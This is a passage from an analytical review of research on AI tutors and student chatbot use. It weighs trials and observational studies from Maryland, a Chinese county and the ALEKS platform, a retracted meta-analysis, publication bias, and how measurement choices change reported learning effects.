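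The effect of supervision is harder to dismiss. In nearly all the trials with school students, a teacher was in the room or a tutor was reading the messages. The two trials in which AI taught without this supervision, StudentBench and Harvard, involved university students or other young adults, and both tested them straight after the lesson. Students doing homework are unsupervised and can open an ordinary chatbot whenever the tutor refuses to give the answer.

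### Weak and negative results

The evidence on homework is weaker. Dai and colleagues tested AI feedback on regular homework and estimated gains of 0.03 to 0.21 SD, none of them statistically significant. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a tutor that drew on course materials in an introductory marketing course. The trial found no significant difference in academic performance, interest in the course or confidence, and students who used the tutor more did no better.

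#### The Maryland chatbot

The worst result comes from a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues). In the autumn of 2025, the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the university's own study assistant to their course pages. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials that the instructor selected. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from English to biology. A newsletter article about the study, *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (LOLGOP, 3 December 2026), reported that the chatbot had lowered grades even among students who did not use it.

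In sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (October 2026), gave only the 0.37 SD figure in its summary. Recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and handing in assignments, fell by 0.90 SD. Homework scores did not rise, so the results do not fit the familiar pattern of better homework and worse exams.

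Only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the assistant. If they alone had caused the 0.37 SD drop in the class average, their scores would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 divided by 0.15). That is an implausibly large effect for a chatbot that many of them opened only once. So either students who never used it also did worse, or something other than the chatbot differed between the classes. In Code in Place, the offer of GPT-4 does seem to have discouraged many students who never opened it. But Maryland's students could already use ChatGPT, so one more chatbot on the course page seems unlikely to have discouraged them so much.

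Differences between instructors are a simpler explanation. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders, or a few who relied less on online quizzes, could change the averages substantially. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that effects this large are implausible when hardly anyone used the tool. Final grades are also a poorer measure of learning than a common exam because they depend on how each instructor marks and weighs coursework.

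Even if the loss is real, it is weak evidence about tutors designed to teach, because the assistant answered directly by default. It had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and less than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had produced no clear findings. The university has postponed its plan to offer the assistant to all 40,000 of its students.

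## Records of students who chose their own AI use

In the Maryland trial, researchers put an assistant on the course page, but few students used it. In one Chinese county, about 80 percent of secondary students started using AI on their own, choosing which tools to use and for which homework. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI use lowered these students' monthly exam scores by 20 percent. Their records span two and a half years and cover every main school subject, which no trial has matched. But students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimate depends on whether users would otherwise have kept scoring like students who never started.

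Records from an American mathematics platform also suggest that students have learned less since ChatGPT appeared, though the loss is smaller. The records don't show which students used AI, but they don't rely on students remembering when they started using it.

### The Chinese county

The county, in central China, has more than a million people and an income per head of just under $6,000. In late June 2025 the local education bureau surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools, about 90 percent of the county's secondary students. The survey asked when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. Teachers told students to look up the registration date in their AI apps before answering.

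The bureau also supplied scores from monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework, and the time between a student opening each assignment online and handing it in. Strömberg and colleagues express each score as a percentage of the average among students not yet using AI, so a score of 80 is 20 percent below that average.

Almost nobody in the county used AI in September 2022, and use stayed low throughout 2023. Adoption sped up in September 2024 and again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. Many users in the survey had therefore been using AI for less than a year.

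In the researchers' difference-in-differences analysis, the baseline is each student's last score before the month they started, and the comparison group is the students who never started:

effect = (users' score now − users' score before starting) − (never-users' score now − never-users' score then)

Suppose students who started using AI in January 2024 averaged 100 in December 2023 and 83 in July, while students who never used it went from 99 to 102. The users lost 17 points and the others gained 3, so the estimated effect is −20 points. The researchers repeated this for every starting month and averaged the results by how long students had been using AI.

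| Effect of starting to use AI | Average over all months since starting | 6 to 10 months after starting |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +11% | +18% |
| Time per assignment | −12 minutes | −19 minutes |
| Monthly exam score | −13% | −20% |

Time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. After six months, homework scores were up by 18 percent of the average score and exam scores were down by 20 percent, a gap of 38 percent.

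The exam loss was small in the first month and took about six months to reach its full size. In Turkey, students with an ordinary chatbot did worse within a single session. Strömberg and colleagues think the timing differed because the Turkish chatbot came with the homework questions already loaded, whereas the Chinese students had to work out how to use general-purpose tools. With each month of use, students have also done more of the tested material with AI.

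### Which subjects and students lost most

| Subject | Effect on monthly exams, 6 to 10 months after starting |
|---|---|
| Social sciences (average) | −27% |
| Science and mathematics (average) | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |

The entrance exams for high school and college produced much the same ranking. Trials of AI tutoring have concentrated on mathematics, programming and foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects with the largest losses.

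The ranking is hard to reconcile with students' reported use of AI. In the survey, 66 percent used it for mathematics and 55 percent for English, but only 30 to 40 percent used it for any other subject. So at most about half of AI users used it for geography or politics. If the rest lost nothing in those subjects, the students who did use it must have lost more than 50 percent, which is hard to believe. Perhaps students who outsource their mathematics homework also stop working at geography, or they under-reported their use. Otherwise, something besides AI homework must have lowered the scores.

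Students who reported up to one hour of AI use a week scored 5 percent lower, and those who reported five hours or more scored 30 percent lower. Harm from AI use could explain this pattern, but students reported their hours at the end of the period, and those who had fallen behind may have turned to AI more often as a result.

Students in grades 7 to 9 lost 24 percent, and those in grades 10 to 12 lost 17 percent. Teachers told the researchers that the older students had more supervised work and stricter limits on AI. Boys lost 21.6 percent and girls 18.4 percent, mostly because boys used AI for more hours. Students with high earlier scores lost more than those with low ones.

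### Entrance exams: the average loss and the headline loss

The most widely repeated figures are a 24 percent loss on the Zhongkao, the exam for entry to senior high school, and an 18 percent loss on the Gaokao, the college entrance exam. Both apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years before the exam. The average loss across all users was about 7 percent.

| Effect on scores in June 2025 | All users | Started two or more years earlier |
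|---|---|---|
| Zhongkao (grade 9) | −7% | −24% |
| Monthly exam, grade 9 | −14% | −21% |
| Gaokao (grade 12) | −7% | −18% |
| Monthly exam, grade 12 | −11% | −14% |

The average loss is smaller because the entrance exams cover several years of material. A student who began using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI, while a monthly exam mainly tests recent lessons.

In news coverage of the study, Riley (2026) blurred this distinction by writing in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* that "overall student performance" on the high school entrance exam had fallen by 24 percent. Even the 7 percent figure applies only to AI users, who were about four fifths of the students taking these exams, so the overall average would have fallen by closer to 5 or 6 percent.

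The evidence from entrance exams is also weaker than the evidence from monthly ones. Students sit each entrance exam once, so Strömberg and colleagues had no earlier score on the same exam and used the monthly exam just before each student started AI as the baseline. They also compared users with non-users directly, mostly adjusting for an earlier exam and family background, and found losses of about 5 to 6 percent. The grade 12 students' Zhongkao scores support this comparison. They took that exam in June 2022, before they had AI, and those who later used AI scored the same as those who didn't.

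Another weakness of the two-year figures is that they depend on students who said they had started using AI by June 2023. Few students in the county used AI then, and Doubao, now one of the most popular tools there, did not yet exist.

### A smaller penalty for later users

The penalty after five months of use fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025. AI tools improved greatly over those years, so better tools did not bring larger losses. The decline could have occurred because different kinds of students started later, but the researchers found a similar decline when they followed only students who said they had started in October 2022. They suggest that students or teachers were adapting.

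AI still lowered the county's average exam score by more over time because many more students took it up. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that it lowered the average for all students, including non-users, by 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024 and by 9.9 percent by June 2025.

Teachers may have been slow to notice because most see a student's marks in only one subject. Among students who didn't use AI, a fall of 20 percent within six months appeared in about 4 percent of the monthly records for a single subject, but almost never in a student's average across all subjects. Parents saw the fall across all subjects, but it built up over months while homework marks were improving.

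### How homework time points to outsourcing

Strömberg and colleagues inferred that students were outsourcing work to AI from how long assignments took, because the records don't show what students typed into a chatbot. Students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes, and those who took longer scored higher on both homework and exams. More than half of AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. These students' homework marks were very high, about what AI tools score on similar questions, but their exam marks were very low.

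The researchers therefore counted an average below 50 minutes as outsourcing and one below 45 as full outsourcing.

| Share of AI users | All users | More than five months after starting |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing (under 50 minutes) | 58% | 81% |
| Full outsourcing (under 45 minutes) | 34% | 50% |

These percentages are shares of AI users. An earlier version of the article, *The 50 Percent Problem* (Riley, 2026), applied the 50 percent to all students, which made full outsourcing sound more common than it was. The later version corrects this.

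Homework time is an indirect measure, which *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) lists as a limitation. A student who opens an assignment and then eats dinner appears to have worked the whole time. The researchers checked part of the sample and found that 99 percent of those students finished one assignment before opening the next, so overlapping assignments are not a serious problem. Breaks could still distort the measure, but they would make outsourcing look rarer than it is.

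The cut-off works because hardly anyone without AI finished in under 50 minutes. This is surprising, since students could copy from friends before they had chatbots. Either copying was rare in this county or copying by hand usually took at least 50 minutes.

#### Why longer homework might not restore the loss

AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment scored about the same in exams as non-users who spent the same time. The users' homework marks were higher, which suggests that they did use AI for the assignment. Because students chose for themselves whether to use AI, these records don't establish that AI does no harm when students spend enough time on their work, or that schools should require them to spend that time.

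Strömberg and colleagues warn against this, because students chose how long to work. Those who kept spending an hour may have had parents watching them, known more about the downsides of outsourcing their work, or been better at learning with AI. If the parents made the difference, supervised homework might help everyone. But if the difference was skill at learning with AI, students without that skill would gain little from another 20 minutes with a chatbot. The researchers think motivation is a less likely explanation, since these students had not scored unusually high before they used AI. But earlier marks are a poor measure of motivation, so it remains a possible explanation.

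Students could also easily get around a time requirement. The platform records only when they open and submit the work, so they could paste in the answers and leave the page open for an hour.

Nor is it certain how many of the slower users had AI help with their homework. The researchers offer a short proof that this doesn't matter. Let s be the share of slower users who do their homework with AI, and suppose that the others score the same as non-users:

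users' average = s × (score with AI homework) + (1 − s) × (non-users' score)

If the users' average equals the non-users' score, then the score with AI homework must also equal it for any s above zero. This is true of exact averages, but real averages have margins of error. If only a fifth of the slower users did their homework with AI and each lost 5 points, the group's average would fall by 1 point, which is easy to miss. Some of the slower users had also started too recently for most of the usual loss to appear.

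Riley rejects the claim that AI is harmless at equal study time, partly because so few users kept working long hours. Strömberg told him that only 20 users had ever averaged at least 75 minutes, each for a single month, and that only four spent more than 65 minutes after using AI for over five months. (The paper gives zero instead of four.) These are too few users to support the apparent benefit that some readers saw among the slowest workers in one of the study's graphs. This problem doesn't affect the comparison at 50 to 65 minutes, because 19 percent of users were still above 50 minutes after five months. Those students lost little or nothing by using AI, but they didn't gain anything either.

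### Whether AI caused the fall

In the ten months before the users started using AI, their average exam scores differed from those of never-users by about 0.2 percent. The two groups were also similar in family income, home background and scores from September 2022. This is strong evidence against the simplest objection, that weaker students chose AI or that users' scores were already falling when they started.

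These records can't rule out other changes in the month a student started using AI. A student might lose interest in school and start using AI to get the homework out of the way, or get a first smartphone and install games along with Doubao. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events should also have lowered scores among students who didn't use AI, particularly in 2022 and 2023, when few students used it. They found only five non-users whose average fell by more than 20 percent over six months. So a common event unrelated to AI can't explain the whole loss, though smaller setbacks could still account for part of it. If AI lets a student stop working without being caught, the resulting loss is an effect of AI.

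The exams are another possible source of error. Henkel notes that the paper gives little information about their quality. Teachers at each school wrote and marked the monthly exams, and they could have changed the questions as more of their students used AI. But the loss was about 23 percent on exams that were the same across the county. Outside experts write and mark the entrance exams, with two people scoring each answer independently. The researchers also found no sign that students who never used AI did better or worse when more of their classmates used it.

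#### Start dates recalled years later

Strömberg and colleagues align all the data by the month in which students said they first used AI, in some cases almost three years earlier. They consider errors in both directions. If the reported dates were too late, scores would have started to fall before those dates, and they did not. If the dates were too early, for example because students registered months before using the app seriously, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it did, but its final size would be about right.

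This is a good answer, but it makes the data look remarkably clean. People who rely on memory can give dates that are too early or too late, and if even some students had given late dates, there should have been a slight fall before the reported start. The sharp break is easier to believe if most students checked the date in the app. Their teachers told them to, but the researchers couldn't see whether they had.

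Some students may also have hidden their AI use because the survey came from the education bureau through their own teachers. Those students would be counted as never-users, which would make the estimated loss too small.

#### Users who started before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but one group of students in the study said they had started using generative AI in October 2022. The earliest estimates, for February 2023, are for students who said they had started in September. Five months after these reported start dates, the estimated exam loss was already about 25 percent.

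Earlier text generators existed, but it is hard to see how students in a fairly poor Chinese county could have used them for enough homework to lose a quarter of their marks. The researchers offer no explanation beyond a footnote saying that some Chinese students got around the national ban on GPT with a VPN, software that hides a user's location. A VPN could explain how a student used ChatGPT in December 2022, but not in October, before its release.

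Wrong dates alone don't explain the results, because if these students had started a year later, their scores should not have fallen by early 2023. Some may have been using another kind of homework app that gave them answers and later added generative AI. In that case the registration date would be right and the loss would be real, but generative AI would not have caused it. Or these students may have differed from the never-users in some way that the earlier scores don't show.

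The puzzle concerns a small group and only slightly weakens the 20 percent estimate, since many more students started in 2024, when capable Chinese tools were easy to get. It casts more doubt on the results that rely on early starters, including the fall in the penalty from 25 to 16 percent and the two-year losses on the entrance exams.

#### Effects larger than the missing homework

The monthly exam loss equals 1.4 SD. The figure is this large partly because it averages over subjects, but the loss in mathematics alone is still 0.84 SD, almost three times the average gain from human tutoring. The Turkish trial found a similar percentage loss, but it equaled only 0.19 SD. *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a World Bank blog post about the study, concludes that unrestricted use of AI could swamp the gains from carefully controlled uses.

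The lost study time looks too small to explain a 20 percent fall in exam scores. Students in the county study 42 to 44 hours a week, 35 of them in class, and AI use cut homework time by 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 percent of the total. Strömberg and colleagues answer that homework is especially useful practice, that missing it makes later lessons harder to follow, and that students who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource weekday work too. These explanations are plausible, but the records don't measure weekday outsourcing or attention in class.

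Riley asked three unnamed education researchers to review the study's methods, and all three approved of them. The evidence that scores fell after students started using AI is strong, and using AI for homework is the most likely main cause. The exact size of the loss is much less certain, and data from one county isn't enough to determine it.

### Word problems and graph problems in the United States

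*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of recalled start dates by not asking students about AI. It used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The study compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer in seconds, with graph problems, which are much harder to give to a chatbot because the student must read a plot and move points or lines on the screen. If AI changed how students work, their work on the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT's release.

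One of the researchers sorted 100 problems into these two types. An AI model matched 86 percent of the researcher's labels and then sorted the remaining problems. Sorting errors would usually make the two types look more alike and the effect look smaller.

#### Less time on word problems

The first dataset has 3.2 million attempts at practice problems between 2015 and 2025, from grade 5 to college algebra. Rismanchian and colleagues fitted this model:

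log(time) = topic + quarter + β × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT)

The topic term accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter term accounts for changes that affect all problems at once. β is the extra change in time on word problems each quarter. For college students it was −0.0284, a fall of about 2.8 percent a quarter. Over 11 quarters, that adds up to a fall of about 27 percent relative to graph problems, because e^(11 × −0.0284) is about 0.73.

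| Students | Change in time on word problems after 11 quarters, relative to graph problems | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The main figures are for the end of the period. A model that assumes a single drop gives 10 percent for college and 14 percent for high school, which are closer to averages over the whole period.

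Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the two types were not on parallel trends. Because this drift was in the opposite direction to the later fall, allowing for it makes the fall larger, about 36 percent for college students and 37 percent for high school students. But the drift went up and down over the years, so it might not have continued.

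Students might spend less time on word problems because they use AI or because they have got better at solving them. Rismanchian and colleagues tested these explanations with 12.2 million responses from ALEKS PPL, a test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it at home and others under supervision. Time on word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems at home but didn't change under supervision, where the margin of error was about 3 percent. Students who had got better at word problems should have been faster in both settings, so AI use at home is a much better explanation.

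#### Fewer correct answers under supervision

New students usually take the placement test once at home, practise on the platform and then take it again. The researchers used the second test to measure what students had learned. The software matches most questions to each student's level, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers used only the one question in 30 that it assigns without regard to the student's earlier answers. That left 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions from mid-2020 to the end of 2025.

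After 11 quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem had fallen by 25 percent relative to the odds for a graph problem, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 percent. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem", about 6 percent of the shuffles produced a change at least this large. When they shuffled only among problems of similar difficulty, about 3 percent did. Both figures are close to the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

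FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* seems to confuse the odds of a correct answer with the percentage correct. It says students' odds of solving these word problems correctly fell by 25 percent, and describes this as a drop from about 80 percent correct to about 60 percent. But 80 percent correct is odds of 4 to 1, and reducing those odds by 25 percent gives 3 to 1, or 75 percent correct. A drop to 60 percent correct would reduce the odds by more than 60 percent.

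On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain both this gain and the loss on supervised tests. The gain is almost certainly due to students using AI during the test, but the loss could have a separate cause. For example, if new college students had become weaker readers, they would do worse on supervised word problems and no worse on graphs, while students at home could still get the answers from a chatbot. Response times under supervision didn't change, so they give no sign of weaker reading, but they don't rule it out.

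The "before" period for this comparison is also short and mostly falls within the pandemic. Removing the quarters up to mid-2021 barely changed the estimate, which is reassuring.

The larger limitation is that the practice records and the placement tests come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who pasted word problems later gave wrong answers on the test. Placement scores also reflect what students learned at school as well as their practice on the platform. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The company has little obvious reason to want evidence that students learn less on its platform, but other researchers will need to repeat the analysis.

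If the share of correct answers fell from 80 to 75 percent, the American students lost about 6 percent of their previous score on word problems. The fairest comparison is with the 9.9 percent loss across all students in the Chinese county, because both figures mix users with non-users. The two losses are roughly similar in size, but the American estimate could be close to zero, and it would not include any harm that AI also did to work on graph problems.

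## How measurement changes the result

Published averages across many studies also differ, by a factor of more than four, although they should be steadier than results from one county or one mathematics platform. *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking* (Wang and Fan, 2025) combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 SD. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 studies and got 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29.

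The larger figure no longer stands, because the journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), the editor cited discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis, and Wang and Fan had not answered the journal's messages. Readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times in its first month. Much earlier than the retraction, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* had reported numerous errors in the data taken from the original studies and urged the editors to consider retracting the paper.

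### Why the averages disagree

Fixing those errors would probably not have brought 0.867 down to 0.19. Deng and colleagues (2025) separately reviewed 62 studies under similar rules and found an effect of 0.70 SD.

Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, describe the rules both reviews used to include studies. Wang and Fan accepted any experiment in English on a relevant topic that had one group with ChatGPT, one group without it and usable numbers. They also accepted quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare groups they did not form at random. Neither review required studies to test students without AI. Lawson and colleagues found that in the underlying studies, the ChatGPT group often differed from the control group in other ways too, such as the teaching method, the time spent or the amount of practice for the test. Many studies did not report enough detail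 to tell.

Small studies can also exaggerate an effect if journals publish only statistically significant results, even when every research team does honest work. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT*, 33 of Wang and Fan's 51 studies had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. Suppose that the true effect of ChatGPT is 0.2 SD and that many teams each test it on two groups of 35. The margin of error in a trial of that size is about 0.47 SD, so only a gain at least that large is statistically significant. About one team in eight will find such a gain by luck, and those gains will average about 0.6 SD. If journals publish only these results, the average of the published studies will be about three times the true effect.

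This is publication bias. Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues checked Wang and Fan's data for it within a week of the paper's publication. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reports that the effects shrink greatly after a correction and that the evidence of a benefit disappears. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and other colleagues then corrected 1,840 results from 67 reviews for the same bias. The corrected average was 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected average, with a plausible range of 0.000 to 0.323.

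That is almost exactly Contractor and Reyes's figure, but the match may be a coincidence, since the larger analysis includes older kinds of AI and studies with weak designs. Bartoš and colleagues also estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.9 SD, so a teacher can learn very little about any particular tool from the average.

#### Stricter rules and smaller averages

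Contractor and Reyes included only randomised experiments that had at least 50 participants, all students, and a test taken without AI. The control group could not have AI or a special substitute for it, such as a human tutor. These rules exclude both favourable and unfavourable results. The Harvard physics trial doesn't qualify because its comparison group had active learning. The study by Liu and colleagues, which found losses, doesn't qualify because its participants were members of the public recruited online.

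Even these 14 studies show signs of the small-study problem. The simple average effect is about 0.09 SD in the seven with at least 275 participants and about 0.36 SD in the seven with fewer than 200. Unpublished small studies could explain the difference, since Contractor and Reyes's method doesn't correct for publication bias. So could the subject, since four of the small studies involved medical or dental students and none of the large ones did. But the true average for experiments like these is more likely to be below 0.19 SD than above it.

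*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a review of mathematics alone that adds new studies every two months, gives a higher figure. Its November version puts the effect at 0.52 SD across 37 studies (plausible range 0.32 to 0.72), with no evidence of publication bias. Its inclusion rules are looser than Contractor and Reyes's, since 17 of the 37 studies did not assign students at random. The 12 studies that randomised individual students average 0.35 SD, with a range of 0.05 to 0.67 that includes 0.19. But the eight that randomised whole classes average 0.70 SD, so a lack of randomisation can't be the whole reason for the high figure.

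Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University, did not average results across studies in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. They judged that 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection at the end of June 2026 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others were not designed to test cause and effect, because the collection includes descriptive studies and reviews of other research. The 868 papers added since the previous review give a fairer measure of quality. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or other studies designed to test cause and effect, and 32 met the standard.

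An AI model screened the papers first and passed only 97 to human reviewers, so it may have rejected some good ones. Some of the studies that passed are tiny, including programming experiments with 20, 22 and 24 participants.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce their work, though neither use has consistent effects. They cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 199 American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation than from one that gave hints first. This is the opposite of the Turkish result, and averaging the two studies would hide the disagreement. The results may differ because teachers wrote the Turkish tutor's hints, while the AI wrote its own in the American experiment.

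### The same loss in percent and in standard deviations

These averages are all in standard deviations, but much of the news about AI and exams has been in percent. The mathematics results from Turkey and China show how much the choice matters. In the Turkish trial, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 5.4 points lower in the exam than the control group, which had a mean of 32.1 points and an SD of 27.7:

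5.4 ÷ 32.1 = 16.8 percent of the mean

5.4 ÷ 27.7 = 0.19 SD

The two answers look alike (0.17 and 0.19) because the SD was almost as large as the mean. In the Chinese county, students who started using AI lost 22 percent in mathematics, which equals 0.84 SD. The SD there must therefore have been only about 26 percent of the mean, since 0.22 ÷ 0.84 is 0.26. The general rule is:

loss in SD = loss in percent ÷ SD as a percentage of the mean

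| Exam | Loss in percent | SD as a percentage of the mean | Loss in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, mathematics | 17% | 86% | 0.19 |
| China, mathematics | 22% | 26% | 0.84 |
| China, average of all subjects | 20% | 14% | 1.4 |

The Chinese loss in mathematics is about 30 percent larger than the Turkish one when both are measured in percent, but more than four times as large when they are measured in standard deviations (SD). If the Turkish scores had been as close together as the Chinese ones, the 17 percent Turkish loss would have been about 0.65 SD.

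The Turkish scores were probably so spread out because the exam was short and hard. On such a test, luck on one problem can change a student's mark a lot. A monthly exam usually has more questions, so luck affects the mark less, and averaging across subjects reduces its effect further.

Percentages have a different weakness because they depend on how easy the marks are to get. If the Turkish graders had given everyone 20 free points, the mean would have risen to 52.1 and the loss would have fallen from 17 to 10 percent. Nobody would have learned any more, and the loss would still be 0.19 SD. Students can gain free points in much the same way on multiple-choice tests by guessing.

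Standard deviations are better than points for showing how far a student falls behind others. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student who loses 0.19 SD would still outscore about 42 percent of the class, while one who loses 0.84 SD would outscore only 20 percent. Relative standing matters in China, where exam rank decides which high school a student can enter. A teacher who wants to know how much of the course a student hasn't learned would find the points lost and the exam questions more useful.

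Researchers also have to choose which SD to divide by. Where possible, Strohmaier and colleagues use the SD of a test taken before the lessons, while Contractor and Reyes divide their Middlebury results by the control group's SD on the test taken afterwards. The choice can make a large difference when students start out knowing almost nothing, because their first scores are close together and so have a small SD. An extra gain of 5 points is 0.5 SD when divided by a first-test SD of 10, but 0.25 SD when divided by a second-test SD of 20.

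### AI allowed in the test

Scores can also rise without any extra learning if students may use AI during the test. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (Benedek and Sziklai, 2025) describes a spring 2025 experiment with about 95 students at Corvinus University of Budapest. The students were taking a course in operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. The researchers randomly chose half of them to have access to AI in class and in exams. The other half took their midterms in a computer lab with no internet. Both groups could use their notes.

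| Average score | AI group | Offline group | Who had AI in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First midterm (out of 18) | 12.6 | 10.9 | AI group only |
| Second midterm (out of 18) | 11.5 | 5.9 | AI group only |
| Final exam (out of 54) | 40.5 | 41.5 | Everyone |
| True-or-false paper test (out of 50) | 30.1 | 27.7 | Nobody |

On the second midterm, the AI group scored almost twice as high as the offline group, but the difference disappeared on the final exam, when everyone had AI. A review that accepted any measure of performance could have counted the midterm result as a huge gain in learning.

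The researchers had not planned to give everyone AI. They had expected the offline group to do better on the paper test, their main measure of learning. But offline students complained that the AI group could get the same grades with far less work, even though the researchers added points to the lower-scoring group's marks to make the averages equal. About a dozen students went to the media, and one appealed to Hungary's state secretary for higher education. A week before the exam period, the university merged the groups and allowed everyone to use AI in the final. The offline students then had much less reason to study, which made the comparison on the paper test unreliable.

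Both groups did badly on that test. Guessing alone would earn 25 out of 50, so a score of 30 corresponds to knowing 10 answers and guessing the other 40. By the same calculation, the offline group knew about 5. Benedek and Sziklai conclude that uncontrolled AI use reduced students' knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. No earlier class had taken the paper test, and students in the two previous years could also use AI in their exams. The paper test was worth only 10 of the course's 100 points, and students could get a top grade even if they scored zero on it, so many may not have tried. The results do show that an exam taken with AI can be a very poor guide to knowledge, because the same students earned about three quarters of the points in the final exam, where they could use AI.

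### Other choices that change the answer

The comparison group can matter as much as the AI tool. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.68 SD in studies where both groups had a teacher, but only 0.09 SD where AI replaced the teacher and the control group still had one. The second estimate comes from four studies, and the true effect could range from a loss of 0.35 SD to a gain of 0.52 SD. Still, results from adding AI to ordinary lessons are not a reliable guide to what happens when a school replaces a teacher with AI.

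An experiment that fixes study time can show a gain where a study of homework would show a loss. Suppose a chatbot helps students learn 20 percent more per minute, but they stop 30 percent sooner, which is about how much homework time fell in the Chinese county. A laboratory experiment with fixed time will show a 20 percent gain, while a study of homework will show a 16 percent loss, because 1.2 × 0.7 is 0.84. Both results are correct, but only the second shows what would happen at home. Even in the Middlebury laboratory, the seven students who used AI only to write for them finished about 15 percent sooner than those who used it only to explain things, though with so few students this could be chance.

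Tests that closely match the lessons tend to favour the group that had the lessons. The final assessment in the Nigerian after-school programme covered English, but also AI and digital skills that the programme had taught directly. Contractor and Reyes therefore included only the English results in their average. Similarly, the gain in the NUMI experiment appeared only on the type of question students had practised.

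Few researchers test students long after the practice. Only 3 of the 74 results that Strohmaier and colleagues collected come from delayed tests. Walker and colleagues found gains three days to a week after the lesson, but no evidence yet on whether they last longer. How long students use AI also matters. Strömberg and colleagues argue that short studies underestimate the long-run harm, because the exam losses in China took months to reach their full size.

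An average can also mix the effect of offering AI with the effect of using it. A week after the Middlebury session, students who had been offered AI were ahead by 0.21 SD, but the estimated gain for those who used it because of the offer was 0.30 SD. When a teacher has the whole class use AI, the result should be compared with the 0.30 SD. If it is compared with the 0.21 SD, the classroom tool may seem more effective than ChatGPT simply because more students used it.

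### Whether exams without AI are the right target

Some of these choices would matter less if schools didn't need to measure what students can do without AI. Most adults will have AI at work, so perhaps students should have it in exams, just as accountants are judged on work they do with a spreadsheet. On this view, homework done with AI is a more realistic test than a closed-book exam, and a lower exam score may be no more worrying than being slow at long division.

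Benedek and Sziklai used to let students use AI and other online resources in their course's exams. They started in the 2022/23 academic year because they wanted to test whether students could turn a business problem into a mathematical model, rather than what they remembered. At first this worked, since few students used AI and it wasn't good enough to replace learning the material. A year later, one student handed in answers to other students' questions along with his own. He had given a chatbot the whole program that generated the exam papers and copied its output without reading it. By the spring of 2025, AI could practically guarantee a pass.

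An exam that AI can pass alone doesn't measure what the student contributes. That matters even if graduates will always have AI, because an employer who can get the same answer from a chatbot has little reason to pay a graduate for it.

Workers also need to notice when AI is wrong. The Turkish students copied arithmetic mistakes they should have been able to catch. But knowing the subject may not be enough to make someone good at using AI. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Anand and Idan with 179 undergraduates, in which students who were better at prompting AI and checking its output learned more from ChatGPT. Their grades and prior knowledge made no difference to how much they gained. This is a reason to teach students to use AI as well as test them without it.

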